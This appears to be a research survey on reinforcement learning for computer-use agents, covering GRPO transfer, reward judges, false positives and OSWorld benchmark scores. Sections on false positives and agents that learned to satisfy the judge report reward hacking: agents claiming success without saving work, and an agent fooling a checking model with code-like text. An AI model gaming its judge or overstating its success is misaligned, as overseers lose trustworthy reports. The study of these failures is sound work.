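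Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score from 40.5% to 48.2% on the trained categories but lowered it from 23.0% to 21.6% on the others. It also raised the score of EvoCUA-8B, a model already specialised for computer use, by 4.9 points on the trained categories and lowered it by 1.4 points on the others.

The test for the trained categories also has 222 tasks, which appear to be the same ones the models had practised. The 7.7-point gain therefore measures how much an agent improves at tasks it has practised, and may overstate how much it would improve at new tasks in the same applications.

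The losses are too small to show that GRPO did harm, since a drop of 1.4 points on 139 tasks is only about two tasks. A more reasonable conclusion is that practice in one set of applications did not help with the others. If RL had taught the models general habits, such as checking whether a click had worked, their scores on the held-out categories should have risen as well.

Results were mixed on a third test, WindowsAgentArena, which adapts OSWorld's approach to more than 150 tasks in Windows. After GRPO, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking improved from 19.2% to 23.3%, while EvoCUA-8B barely changed, going from 24.4% to 24.2%. The general-purpose Qwen model evidently learned something on Ubuntu that it could use on Windows, which EvoCUA-8B may already have learned during its specialised training.

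### How advice on each step changed the result

The method that gives *ComputerSD* its name adds a second model, the analyser, to GRPO. The analyser compares the screens before and after each action, judges whether the action helped, and writes a short note on what to do and what to avoid. The system then calculates how probable the agent's original response would have been if the agent had read this note first. If the note makes a click more probable, that is a reason to reinforce the click, and a drop in probability is a reason to discourage it.

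The notes can mislead, so the system checks them against the analyser's judgment of the step. Let $s$ be that judgment and $\delta$ the change in the logarithm of a token's probability. The system gives the token the weight

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5 s \delta}}.$$

For a good step ($s = 1$), a note that doubles a token's probability gives a $\delta$ of 0.69 and a weight of 0.97. A note that halves the probability gives a $\delta$ of −0.69 and a weight of 0.03, so a note that would discourage a good action has almost no effect.

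With this method, scores on the held-out categories rose by 4.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 3.8 for EvoCUA-8B. Both models also improved on WindowsAgentArena, by 5.3 and 3.4 points. They had no access to the analyser during these tests, so the improvement was in the agents themselves.

Across all 361 tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 37.9% with GRPO and 39.8% with the full method. It scored 36.6% when the team removed the weights and 35.0% when they replaced the notes on each step with fixed advice written in advance. Both scores are below the GRPO result, so extra feedback of lower quality was worse than no extra feedback.

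The method is also slower, processing about 210 attempts an hour against 370 for GRPO. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, it matched GRPO's final score with 56% of the attempts but took almost as long. On EvoCUA-8B, it needed only 22% of the attempts and took about 60% less time.

### Two results that seem to disagree

ByteDance's UI-TARS-2, by contrast, also improved on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, even though most of its RL tasks, apart from the games, took place in a browser. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* takes this as evidence that RL on particular tasks can produce "broadly transferable skills". Several differences between the projects could explain why GRPO on 222 desktop tasks did not produce similar transfer.

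The two teams meant different things by unfamiliar tasks. ByteDance says desktops and phones were not the primary focus of RL, so its model may have had some practice on them. ByteDance also averaged in specialist models trained on other kinds of task, including terminal work. The ComputerSD experiment excluded its held-out categories from RL entirely, so ByteDance's test was easier to pass.

ByteDance's training tasks were also much more varied. Its agent practised on 690 websites, on research questions and on games, so a trick that worked in only one program would have earned little reward overall. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same 222 tasks can benefit from learning where a particular menu is. Model size may also have contributed to the difference, since UI-TARS-2 is far larger than the two 8-billion-parameter models in the other experiment.

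The experiments also differed in the direction of transfer, as ByteDance trained in the browser and tested on the desktop, while the ComputerSD team trained on single desktop applications and tested on the browser and on tasks that combine several programs. Those held-out tasks were harder even before training, when Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking completed 23.0% of them, against 40.5% in the trained categories. An agent might improve at each application and still fail to carry information between them.

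Unlike the ComputerSD team's GRPO, ByteDance's PPO could credit each action separately. If a successful attempt includes a useless habit that is harmless in one program, GRPO reinforces it along with the useful steps, and the habit may then do damage in others.

With the analyser, scores on the held-out categories rose, although the 222 tasks and the 8-billion-parameter models were the same. A narrow set of tasks and a small model therefore do not prevent transfer by themselves. One possible reason for the improvement is more precise feedback on each step, which would support the explanation based on credit.

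The knowledge may instead have come from Kimi K3, a much stronger model from Moonshot AI. The team trained the analyser on 34,188 steps that Kimi K3 had judged and commented on, so the agents could have picked up some of its knowledge of computer use through the analyser's notes. Such knowledge would help in Chrome as well as in Impress. To separate the two explanations, the team could fine-tune the same agents directly on Kimi K3's comments, without RL, and test them on the 139 held-out tasks.

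## How success is judged during training

All the agents in these experiments learned from rewards, so training needed a way to tell which attempts had succeeded. A script can check the slide title, but no such script exists for most of what people do on computers. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Some tasks, such as drawing a picture, have too many acceptable results to list. A script that reads an application's internal data needs separate code for each application and may stop working after an update. Stored answers also go out of date, for example when a company appoints a new chief executive.

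People can judge almost any attempt, but they are too slow for RL training. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent about 800 hours labelling 1,019 runs, with three annotators per run. By their count, a modest RL experiment with 200 updates, each using 16 attempts at 16 tasks, needs 51,200 judgments. At the annotators' pace, that would take about 40,000 hours.

### Four sources of reward

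A *verifier*, such as one of OSWorld's checking scripts, inspects the machine itself, so an agent's claim to have finished does not affect the verdict. It most often errs by rejecting valid work that its writer did not foresee. Wan and colleagues quote figures for AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with human labels, on which rule-based verifiers accepted only 55.9% of the runs that people judged successful. They also compared rule-based verifiers with a judge built on OpenAI's Codex on about 1,000 other runs and found 71 disagreements. A person who re-checked the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the rules agreed with the judge on 48.

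*Matching an answer to a reference* suits research questions. ByteDance used GPT-4o to compare answers for UI-TARS-2's browsing questions, since the same answer can be worded in several ways. This method takes few resources, but it only works for tasks that end in an answer, and it rewards a lucky guess as much as careful research. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any run in which the agent had not obtained or checked its answer on the computer, even if the answer was correct.

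An *outcome reward model* reads the record of a run and judges whether the agent did the task. ByteDance used one for UI-TARS-2's website tasks. Such a model can judge open-ended work and old recordings of runs on machines that no longer exist. However, each judgment requires a call to a large model, which can wrongly mark a run as a success or a failure.

*Step-level feedback* judges individual actions. In a run that ends with the right slide title, it could still mark a double-click on the thumbnail as a mistake. ComputerSD's analyser gave feedback of this kind. Wrong steps are harder to identify than failed runs. Wan and colleagues' judge had an F1 score of 74.2 for whole runs but only 38.0 for finding wrong steps. (F1 combines precision, the share of a judge's picks that are right, with recall, the share of the right items that it picks.)

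Step scores had mixed effects on training. When Wan and colleagues added the average step score to the reward for the whole run, success on test tasks in Impress rose from 33.6% to 38.8%. When they also gave each step its own reward, the results across six settings ranged from 10.0 points worse to 10.3 points better.

### Generating tasks together with their checkers

A developer can also have a program write tasks and verifiers together. For example, the program could create a presentation with "Draft budget" on slide 2, write an instruction to change that text to "Final budget", and write a script that checks the saved file for the new text. The script is easy to write because the program also created the presentation. ByteDance's generated games worked in a similar way.

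*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) says that environments with hand-written tasks and verifiers are costly to build. It lists several attempts to automate the work, including CUA-Gym, a 2026 project to scale up verifiable tasks for computer-use agents. Generated checkers still can't judge a drawing. Automation also adds a new risk, because if the generating program omits the check that the agent saved the file, every task it writes from the same template will have the same gap.

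One safeguard is to test the verifier before training begins. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its verifier on altered versions of a correct sequence of actions. Some changes should leave the result valid and others should make it invalid, so the test shows whether the verifier can tell them apart.

### UI-TARS-2 as its own judge

According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, UI-TARS-2 scored its own runs on the website tasks for success. It was given the full text history but only the last five screenshots, to keep the input within its context window. ByteDance trained it to score runs with specially annotated data and a separate round of RL on single verdicts.

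The judge achieved an F1 score of 83.8 on 300 human-labelled runs. ByteDance says the judge's false-positive rate, the share of failed runs that it approves, was still relatively high, but doesn't give the figure. It can't be calculated from the F1 score alone, because it also depends on the judge's recall and the share of test runs that succeeded. If recall was 90%, for example, precision would be about 78%, and the false-positive rate would be 11% if 30% of the test runs were successes, 25% if half were, and 58% if 70% were.

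Another risk of using the same model as agent and judge is that it may misread a screen while acting and misread it again while judging. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) object to this kind of self-assessment because it relies on the same perception and reasoning that RL is meant to improve.

### What false positives do to training

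Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time, and its judge approves 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, the judge approves 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures. About a third of these 41 approvals are wrong.

A larger share of approvals is wrong when the agent is weaker. At a 10% success rate, the same judge approves 9 successes and 18 failures, so two-thirds of its approvals are wrong. At a 70% success rate, it approves 63 successes and 6 failures, so fewer than a tenth are wrong. A judge's mistakes therefore do the most damage early in training and on the hardest tasks.

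Training can still work with such a judge, because a success receives an average reward of 0.9 and a failure only 0.2. Random errors would make the updates weaker and noisier without changing their average direction. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the agent can learn the pattern.

ByteDance has a different explanation for why its imperfect judge worked. A failed run may still contain many correct steps, and a false positive rewards those along with the wrong ones. ByteDance thinks the benefit outweighs the harm.

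Reinforcement learning rewards actions relative to an expectation. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at changing the title of slide 2 and saving the file, and opens the correct slide each time. In two attempts, it changes the title and saves the file. In another two, it changes the title, forgets to save and announces success. The judge approves these four attempts and rejects the others. In GRPO, each approved attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected one gets −1. Opening slide 2 appears in all eight attempts, so its credit cancels out, but announcing success without saving gets as much credit as saving the file. PPO, which ByteDance used, has a similar problem because its value function also learns from the judge's verdicts and so would learn to predict approval.

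ByteDance's argument has some merit for tasks that the agent can't yet finish. If all eight attempts fail and the judge approves the two that came closest, the agent learns something useful, whereas a strict verifier would score all eight as zero. This helps only if the judge approves near misses more often than runs that merely sound convincing.

*Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing what the task intended. ByteDance inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking, and benchmark scores rose along with the rewards. But the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* does not compare the model with one trained on reliable rewards, or with one trained after people had removed the false positives. Either comparison would have shown how much the judge's errors reduced the model's performance.

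*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training with a lenient verifier to training with an exact one. Its tasks involve access-control policies, which determine whether a system allows or blocks a request, and a program can compute the exact reward for them. The lenient verifier led to lower true reward in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most. These tasks have little in common with operating a desktop, but the result shows that false positives can do more harm than good.

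### Correcting for known error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan tried to compensate for the judge's mistakes. They wrote 7,560 tasks for a UI-TARS agent on macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's error rates. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. In the slide example, the screenshot could show the new title but might not show whether the agent had saved the file.

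Let $\tilde r$ be the judge's verdict (1 or 0), $e_-$ the share of failures it approves and $e_+$ the share of successes it rejects. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}.$$

With the rates from the earlier example, $e_-$ is 0.2 and $e_+$ is 0.1, so an approval is worth (1 − 0.2)/0.7, about 1.14, and a rejection (0 − 0.2)/0.7, about −0.29. On average, a successful run earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 and a failed run earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same rewards a perfect judge would give.

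Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate agent for each operating system with PPO. The table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks that the agents completed:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL with the judge's raw verdicts | RL with corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4 | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1 | 35.7 | 44.2 |
| OSWorld | 28.3 | 41.8 | 43.2 |

Training with even a judge that saw one screenshot improved the agent on all three systems. It is harder to explain why the correction helped, since it gives every approved run the same reward and every rejected run the same lower one, and so can't identify which approvals are wrong. GRPO's scaling of rewards within each group would cancel the correction entirely. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such rescaling should not affect policy-gradient methods on average, although it can affect how stably PPO learns. They give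 no margin of error, so the 1.4-point difference on OSWorld could be chance.

The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same during training. As the agent improves, it reaches different screens, and the judge may make different mistakes on them.

### How accurate the judges are

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest test of judges for computer-use agents, testing 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs. The runs came from agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, which attempted tasks on websites, Ubuntu, Windows and Android. Three people annotated each run, and if they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined it together. The team also picked out 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which the annotators had disagreed.

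Each judge read the text of the run and the last five screenshots, much like ByteDance's reward model. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, close to the 90% that Sun and colleagues describe as a common working standard for training. On the hard cases, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. About 70% of those runs were failures, so a judge that rejected every run would have done about as well.

The table shows how some of the judges erred, in percentages. OS-Shepherd-9B is the team's own judge, which they trained from Qwen3.5-9B.

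| Judge | Successes approved | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9 | 59.9 | 14.1 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6 | 86.0 | 57.6 |

Most judges were too lenient. Across all 27, two-thirds of the errors were approvals of incomplete tasks. If the judges' error rates stayed the same for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's approvals would be wrong, as would 43% of GPT-4o's and 56% of Qwen3-VL-30B's.

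The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, the judges' accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points. Changing which screenshots the judges received changed accuracy by less than half a point. This is a weakness in a training reward, because the agent writes the text and RL can teach it to write whatever gets approval.

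Combining judges helped little because they tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the best three was about one point more accurate than the best single judge. Rerunning a judge on the same input with some randomness in its output changed 6–9% of its verdicts.

Accurate judges are also expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 judgments in a modest RL experiment would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with their own OS-Shepherd-9B. They trained OS-Shepherd on nearly 100,000 judgments, using only runs on which several strong judges agreed, and then used GRPO to make it better at catching false claims of success. This made it much less lenient, but also made it reject more genuine successes. They tested it as a judge but did not report training an agent with its rewards.

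### Training agents with a judge instead of scripts

Wan and colleagues trained agents with their judge, SeekJudge, in which one model with 9 billion parameters performs four roles. One role describes what changed on screen at each step, and another names the element that the agent clicked. A third generates questions from the resulting text timeline, and a fourth answers each question from a single screenshot. For the slide task, one question might be whether the last screenshot shows unsaved changes.

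The team kept the screenshots separate because showing many at once seemed to make judging harder. They tested an earlier judge, CUAJudge, on 123 runs in which one screenshot was enough to decide the outcome. As they added other screenshots from the same run, its F1 score fell from 68 to 61, even though the decisive screenshot was always included. Adding blank images of the same size did not cause a similar drop.

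The RL experiments used GRPO to train two base models on OSWorld tasks in three areas (Chrome, Impress and the operating system). They compared the benchmark's own scripts with three model-based judges, SeekJudge, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. OSWorld's scripts measured success on separate test tasks, and the table gives the average percentage completed during training.

| Source of reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
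|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |

Agents trained with SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher than agents trained with the scripts, with a standard error of 1.15, even though the scripts also did the final scoring. The script-trained agents succeeded more often on the training tasks, so they may have learned more that was specific to those tasks. Each area had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and SeekJudge's advantage was much smaller for Qwen3-VL-8B.

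SeekJudge gives graded scores, so GRPO can learn from eight failed attempts if some were better than others. Graded scores do not fully explain its advantage over the scripts, because a version that gave only yes-or-no verdicts also beat them, by 35.9% to 30.4%, on Impress, the only setting where it was tested.

The standard version of SeekJudge still relied on scripts to set how it combined its ratings into a reward. Wan and colleagues fitted this step using about 1,000 runs labelled by OSWorld's scripts, which a developer without scripts could not do. On Impress, a version fitted without these runs still reached 36.5%, six points above the script-trained agent, which suggests that the method could work where scripts are unavailable.

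### Agents that learned to satisfy the judge

Wan and colleagues also looked for reward hacking by running OSWorld's scripts on the same training attempts that each judge was rewarding. With Qwen3-VL-8B and CUAJudge, the judge's approval rate rose by 30.1 points over 75 updates, but the success rate measured by the scripts rose by only 5.1, leaving 25.0 points of the apparent improvement unconfirmed. With SeekJudge, 4.2 points were unconfirmed.

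Scripts reject some valid work, so part of the 25-point gap may be real successes. But agents trained with SeekJudge practised on the same tasks and showed a much smaller gap, so script errors probably explain little of the 25 points.

CUAJudge's approval rate was 7.4 points below the scripts' at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. A test on attempts from the untrained agent would have missed the problem, because the judge was more lenient towards the behaviour the agent developed during training. ByteDance's single F1 score for UI-TARS-2 can't rule out a similar shift. UI-TARS-2's rising benchmark scores can't rule it out either, because the agent trained with CUAJudge also succeeded more often while the judge increasingly overstated its success.

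OS-Themis avoided most of this by being strict. It approved fewer attempts than the scripts throughout, and the scripts confirmed all but 2.9 points of the rise in success it reported. But success as measured by the scripts rose only 5.0 points, compared with 16.0 when the scripts supplied the reward. Rejecting too many successful attempts can also limit how much an agent improves.

*Gaia2* reports that, in RL experiments on tasks that required searching for information, an agent began to put increasingly complex code-like text into its tool calls. This led the language model that checked part of the result to approve failed attempts. Adding a general check on the style of the output stopped the behaviour. This agent called tools, but one that types into a form could mislead a checker in the same way.

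*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between two causes of wrong approvals: deliberate exploits by the agent and verifiers too weak to detect a failure. If an agent forgets to save a slide and the verifier only checks the screen, the agent can pass without necessarily having tried to exploit anything. In RL, the reward reinforces the faulty behavior in both cases.

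A weak judge can do more harm as training goes on. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong judge for rewarding written answers in medicine and science. A panel of stronger judges measured the real quality of the answers. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Wan and colleagues stopped training after 75 updates, so it is unknown whether the small gap under SeekJudge would have kept growing.

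## OSWorld scores and what they measure

Developers compare finished agents mainly by their scores on OSWorld. The best score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 90.2% in July 2026, above the 72.4% that people achieved in the original study. Agents improved a great deal in that time, but the tasks, step budgets and testers also changed, so many pairs of scores are not comparable.

The table gives selected scores as percentages of tasks completed. "Verified board" means the official leaderboard for OSWorld-Verified, the repaired edition of the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces that leaderboard as it stood on 7 August. The June 2026 figures come from the developers' own documents, as collected by R&D World (2026).

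| Date | Agent and developer | Score | Edition | Step budget | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4, OpenAI | 12.2 | Original | 15 | Xie and colleagues |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic | 22.0 | Original | 50 | Anthropic |
| Jan 2025 | UI-TARS-72B, ByteDance | 24.6 | Original | 50 | ByteDance |
| Jan 2025 | CUA, OpenAI | 38.1 | Original | 200 | OpenAI |
| Apr 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5, ByteDance | 42.5 | Original | 100 | ByteDance |
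| May 2025 | CUA-o3 (o3 Operator), OpenAI | 42.9 | Original | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Jul 2025 | CUA through the API, OpenAI | 30.5 | Verified | 100 | Verified board |
| Sep 2025 | UI-TARS-2, ByteDance | 47.5 | Unclear | Unclear | ByteDance |
| Oct 2025 | UI-TARS-2, ByteDance | 53.1 | Verified | 100 | Verified board |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | 62.9 | Verified | 100 | Verified board |
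| Mar 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic | 72.1 | Verified | 100 | Verified board |
| Apr 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B, H Company | 80.4 | Verified | 100 | Verified board |
| Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5, OpenAI | 78.7 | Verified | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic | 83.4 | Verified | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent (a framework), Intelligence Indeed | 90.2 | Verified | 100 | Verified board |
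| Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | 83.4 | Verified | 100 | Verified board |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | 86.0 | Verified | 100 | Verified board |

To list an agent on the verified board, the OSWorld team either runs the agent's code itself or accepts monitoring data and records of runs from institutions it trusts, according to Xie and colleagues' project page. A listing therefore does not always mean that outsiders ran the test.

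### The human score of 72.4%

Xie and colleagues also had people attempt the tasks. The testers, who were college students according to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, completed 72.36% of them. They took a median of two minutes per task, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes. Epoch AI expects that much of the extra time went into learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP, an image editor. It attributes the failures to some mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and broken tasks.

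The human score of 72.4% therefore describes students who were new to some of the software. An experienced user would probably do better, so an agent that scores 80% does not necessarily outperform one. The students also worked on the original tasks. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, repaired many of these in July 2025 but kept using the old human score. People might well score higher on the repaired tasks, and comparing an agent's newer score with 72.4% would then overstate how well the agent does relative to people.

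### Prompts, repairs and independent runs

OpenAI published one of the prompts it used to test CUA. Its "helpful tips" include the computer's password and advice to copy and paste text if the agent might make a typing error, and to stay on a website that is already open. OpenAI describes CUA as imprecise at editing text, a weakness that copying helps with. Another tip allows the agent to declare a task infeasible, which is the correct answer to the 30 impossible tasks in OSWorld.

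The prompt also tells CUA to act without asking for permission, because nobody will be watching. OpenAI had trained the model to ask before consequential actions, so the 38.1% score comes from a less cautious agent than the one Operator's users had. The announcement gives no score without the tips. In a small trial of Operator, though, CUA found a suitable London concert hall in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt included hints (exact hours and a mention of the site's filters), and in 3 of 10 without them.

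The OSWorld tasks changed on 28 July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems. The lab had already spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before its first release. It concluded that reliable rewards take more human work than it had imagined.

Some faults were in the setup. In one task, the agent has to insert a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. The setup program pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, but if the word processor had not finished loading, the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place. Such faults could make scores depend on the speed of the tester's computer. The lab moved the benchmark to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 virtual machines can run at once under the same conditions.

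Other repairs changed what counts as success. A task to join two spreadsheet files did not specify what to do with the header rows, so the new script accepts every reasonable answer. One function for comparing documents now returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of pass or fail. Both changes can raise an agent's score even if the agent has not improved. OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance were among those who reported problems, and they had more reason to notice scripts that rejected their agents' valid work than scripts that approved bad work.

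It is unclear how much the repairs changed scores overall, because few agents have scores on both editions under matching conditions. ComputerRL's best agent scored 48.1% on the original tasks and 47.3% on the repaired ones, so the repairs did not help every agent. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checking scripts and left the instructions alone where it could, but Epoch AI found that the July update changed most of the instructions. People often call the repaired edition "OSWorld" too, which makes it hard to tell which edition a developer used.

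CUA's score in the official re-run was lower than OpenAI's figure. ByteDance's comparison table for UI-TARS-1.5 lists CUA at 38.1% with 200 steps and 36.4% with 100, while the API version scored 30.5% with 100 steps on the verified board. XLANG Lab had to write its own code for running the model, guided by another project and the providers' examples, and may not have used OpenAI's tips. The API version may also have differed from the model that OpenAI tested in January.

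Results on the verified board supported ByteDance's figures better. The first UI-TARS scored 24.0% with 15 steps and 25.8% with 50, slightly above the 22.7% and 24.6% that ByteDance reported. The 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5 scored 27.4%, against ByteDance's 27.5%. ByteDance had released the weights of both, so testers could run exactly the same models. UI-TARS-2 scored 53.1%, 5.6 points above the figure in its technical report, perhaps because of the repairs or a newer version of the model. The board has no entry named for the full UI-TARS-1.5, so ByteDance's 42.5% for it lacks a similar check.

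### Step budgets

Agents usually score higher when they may take more actions. OpenAI showed this for CUA in a chart of its score against the step limit, and ByteDance reported the same pattern for UI-TARS-2. The verified board allows a comparison across several models, with all scores in percentages:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
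| CUA through the API | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |

Long tasks explain only part of these gains. Epoch AI cites an analysis of the minimum number of clicks, key presses and text entries each task requires. The median is six, about 12% of tasks need more than 20, and 5% need more than 50. At least 12% of tasks are therefore impossible within 15 steps for an agent that takes one action per step. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 15 points when the limit rose from 15 to 50 steps, and only about 7% of tasks need between 21 and 50 actions.

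Much of the rest of the gain from a higher step limit probably comes from retrying after a failure. Suppose that one try at a task takes 15 steps and succeeds 40% of the time, and that the agent always notices a failure and starts again. It will succeed 40% of the time with 15 steps, 64% with 30 and 78% with 45. Each further try adds less, which fits the small gain that the developers report for CUA from 100 to 200 steps. An agent that doesn't notice its failures gains nothing from a higher limit, because it stops early or repeats the same mistake.

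The size of the gain between 15 and 100 steps doesn't separate agents by how their developers trained them, so it is not a reliable measure of error recovery, the skill that OpenAI credited to RL. UI-TARS-72B, which had no online RL, gained only three points, but CUA, which OpenAI trained with RL on computer tasks, gained only 4.5. The general model o3 gained almost 14 from a much lower start.

The amount of work in a step also varies. Some agents issue several clicks and key presses in one step, and a framework may call functions that replace a dozen clicks. ComputerRL's agent, which can call such functions, scored 46.3% with 15 steps and 47.3% with 50.

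### Audits of OSWorld

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and concluded that about 10% of its tasks had serious errors. One reviewer inspected every task, and another checked a random sample. The stored answer to one task was wrong. Another task asked for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but its scoring script also required the pick-up and return times to be noon. Some scripts were too lax. When asked to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, an agent could pass by shrinking the page to an unreadable 10%.

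Other instructions were merely ambiguous. One task asked for a text box to be aligned to the right, and the two reviewers disagreed about whether this meant the box or the text inside it. An agent could know how to do both and still fail by choosing the wrong one.

The review also found that agents can complete much of OSWorld with little use of the graphical interface:

- About 15% of tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands.
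- In another 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, an agent can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a short script.

Leaving code tools out of the test does not fully prevent models from using code, because they can still open a terminal window and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its test setup included no tool for running code. The verified leaderboard marks which entries have a separate channel for code, and the top entry, at 90.2%, has one.

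About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, which change without warning. The script for one hotel search looked for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. XLANG Lab also had to deal with sites that blocked automated visitors and a speed-test site that had removed the export button its task required. Maintenance continued after the 2025 repairs, and another 10% of the instructions had changed by the time of Epoch AI's review.

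These faults matter most near the top of the scale. Leaving out eight tasks that need Google Drive, testers run 361, and ten per cent of those is about 36. If the scripts for all 36 rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score about 90%. This is not a firm ceiling, because some scripts err in the agent's favour and others have since changed, but scores of 83% to 90% are close enough to it that small differences mean little. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 5 on the verified board is about nine tasks. Most entries also come from a single run, and two runs of Holo3 gave a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

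Scoring only the final state also ignores how the agent reached it. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% by this method, against 83.4% on OSWorld. OSWorld accepts any route to the right result, so an agent may pass some tasks while skipping steps that people consider part of the job.

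### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its partners released a much harder successor with 108 tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) estimates that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times the original's two-minute median. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to charges at a bank, and looking up the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain.

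The design addresses several of the older benchmark's faults. The team hosts its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so website redesigns can't break a task. A simulated user answers questions when information is missing. Two people completed each task and several strong agents attempted it, so that the team could find loopholes in its scoring scripts and correct solutions that the scripts rejected. For example, a script that checked only the stops on a walking route would also have accepted a driving route.

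The new benchmark's tasks are still not a sample of office work, because trained annotators devised about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Only a small share came from interviews with practitioners. The benchmark also does not isolate skill with a mouse, since 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went into code, programming interfaces and direct work on files.

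Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, which are conditions the final state should meet. Epoch AI describes two scores based on these checkpoints. *Binary accuracy*, or full completion, is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. The *partial score* is the average share of checkpoints it passes, with some counting more than others. An agent that prepares the whole expense claim but enters the wrong amount would get most of the partial credit and no credit for completion.

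At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of tasks in full and earning a partial score of 54.8%. Completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to the partial score, so the other 34.2 came from tasks it failed, on which it earned an average of 43% of the credit. Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

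The standard limit is 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, completed 4.6% of tasks at 150 steps, 13.0% at 300 and 13.9% at 500. Its partial score rose from 20.3% to 39.8% and then 49.1%, so the last 200 steps added partial progress but almost no completed tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 13% at all three limits, but it grouped several actions into each step, so the same limit allowed it far more actions.

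### Full completion and partial credit

By autumn 2026, developers were reporting OSWorld 2.0 scores for their new models, but they often gave only the partial score, which is higher. The table uses Yuan and colleagues' results, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, and Steel's tracker, which records who produced each score and how. Snorkel AI is a partner in the benchmark. The leaderboard and tracker date from late November 2026.

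| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | June release | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | June release | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | 500 steps | Snorkel AI |
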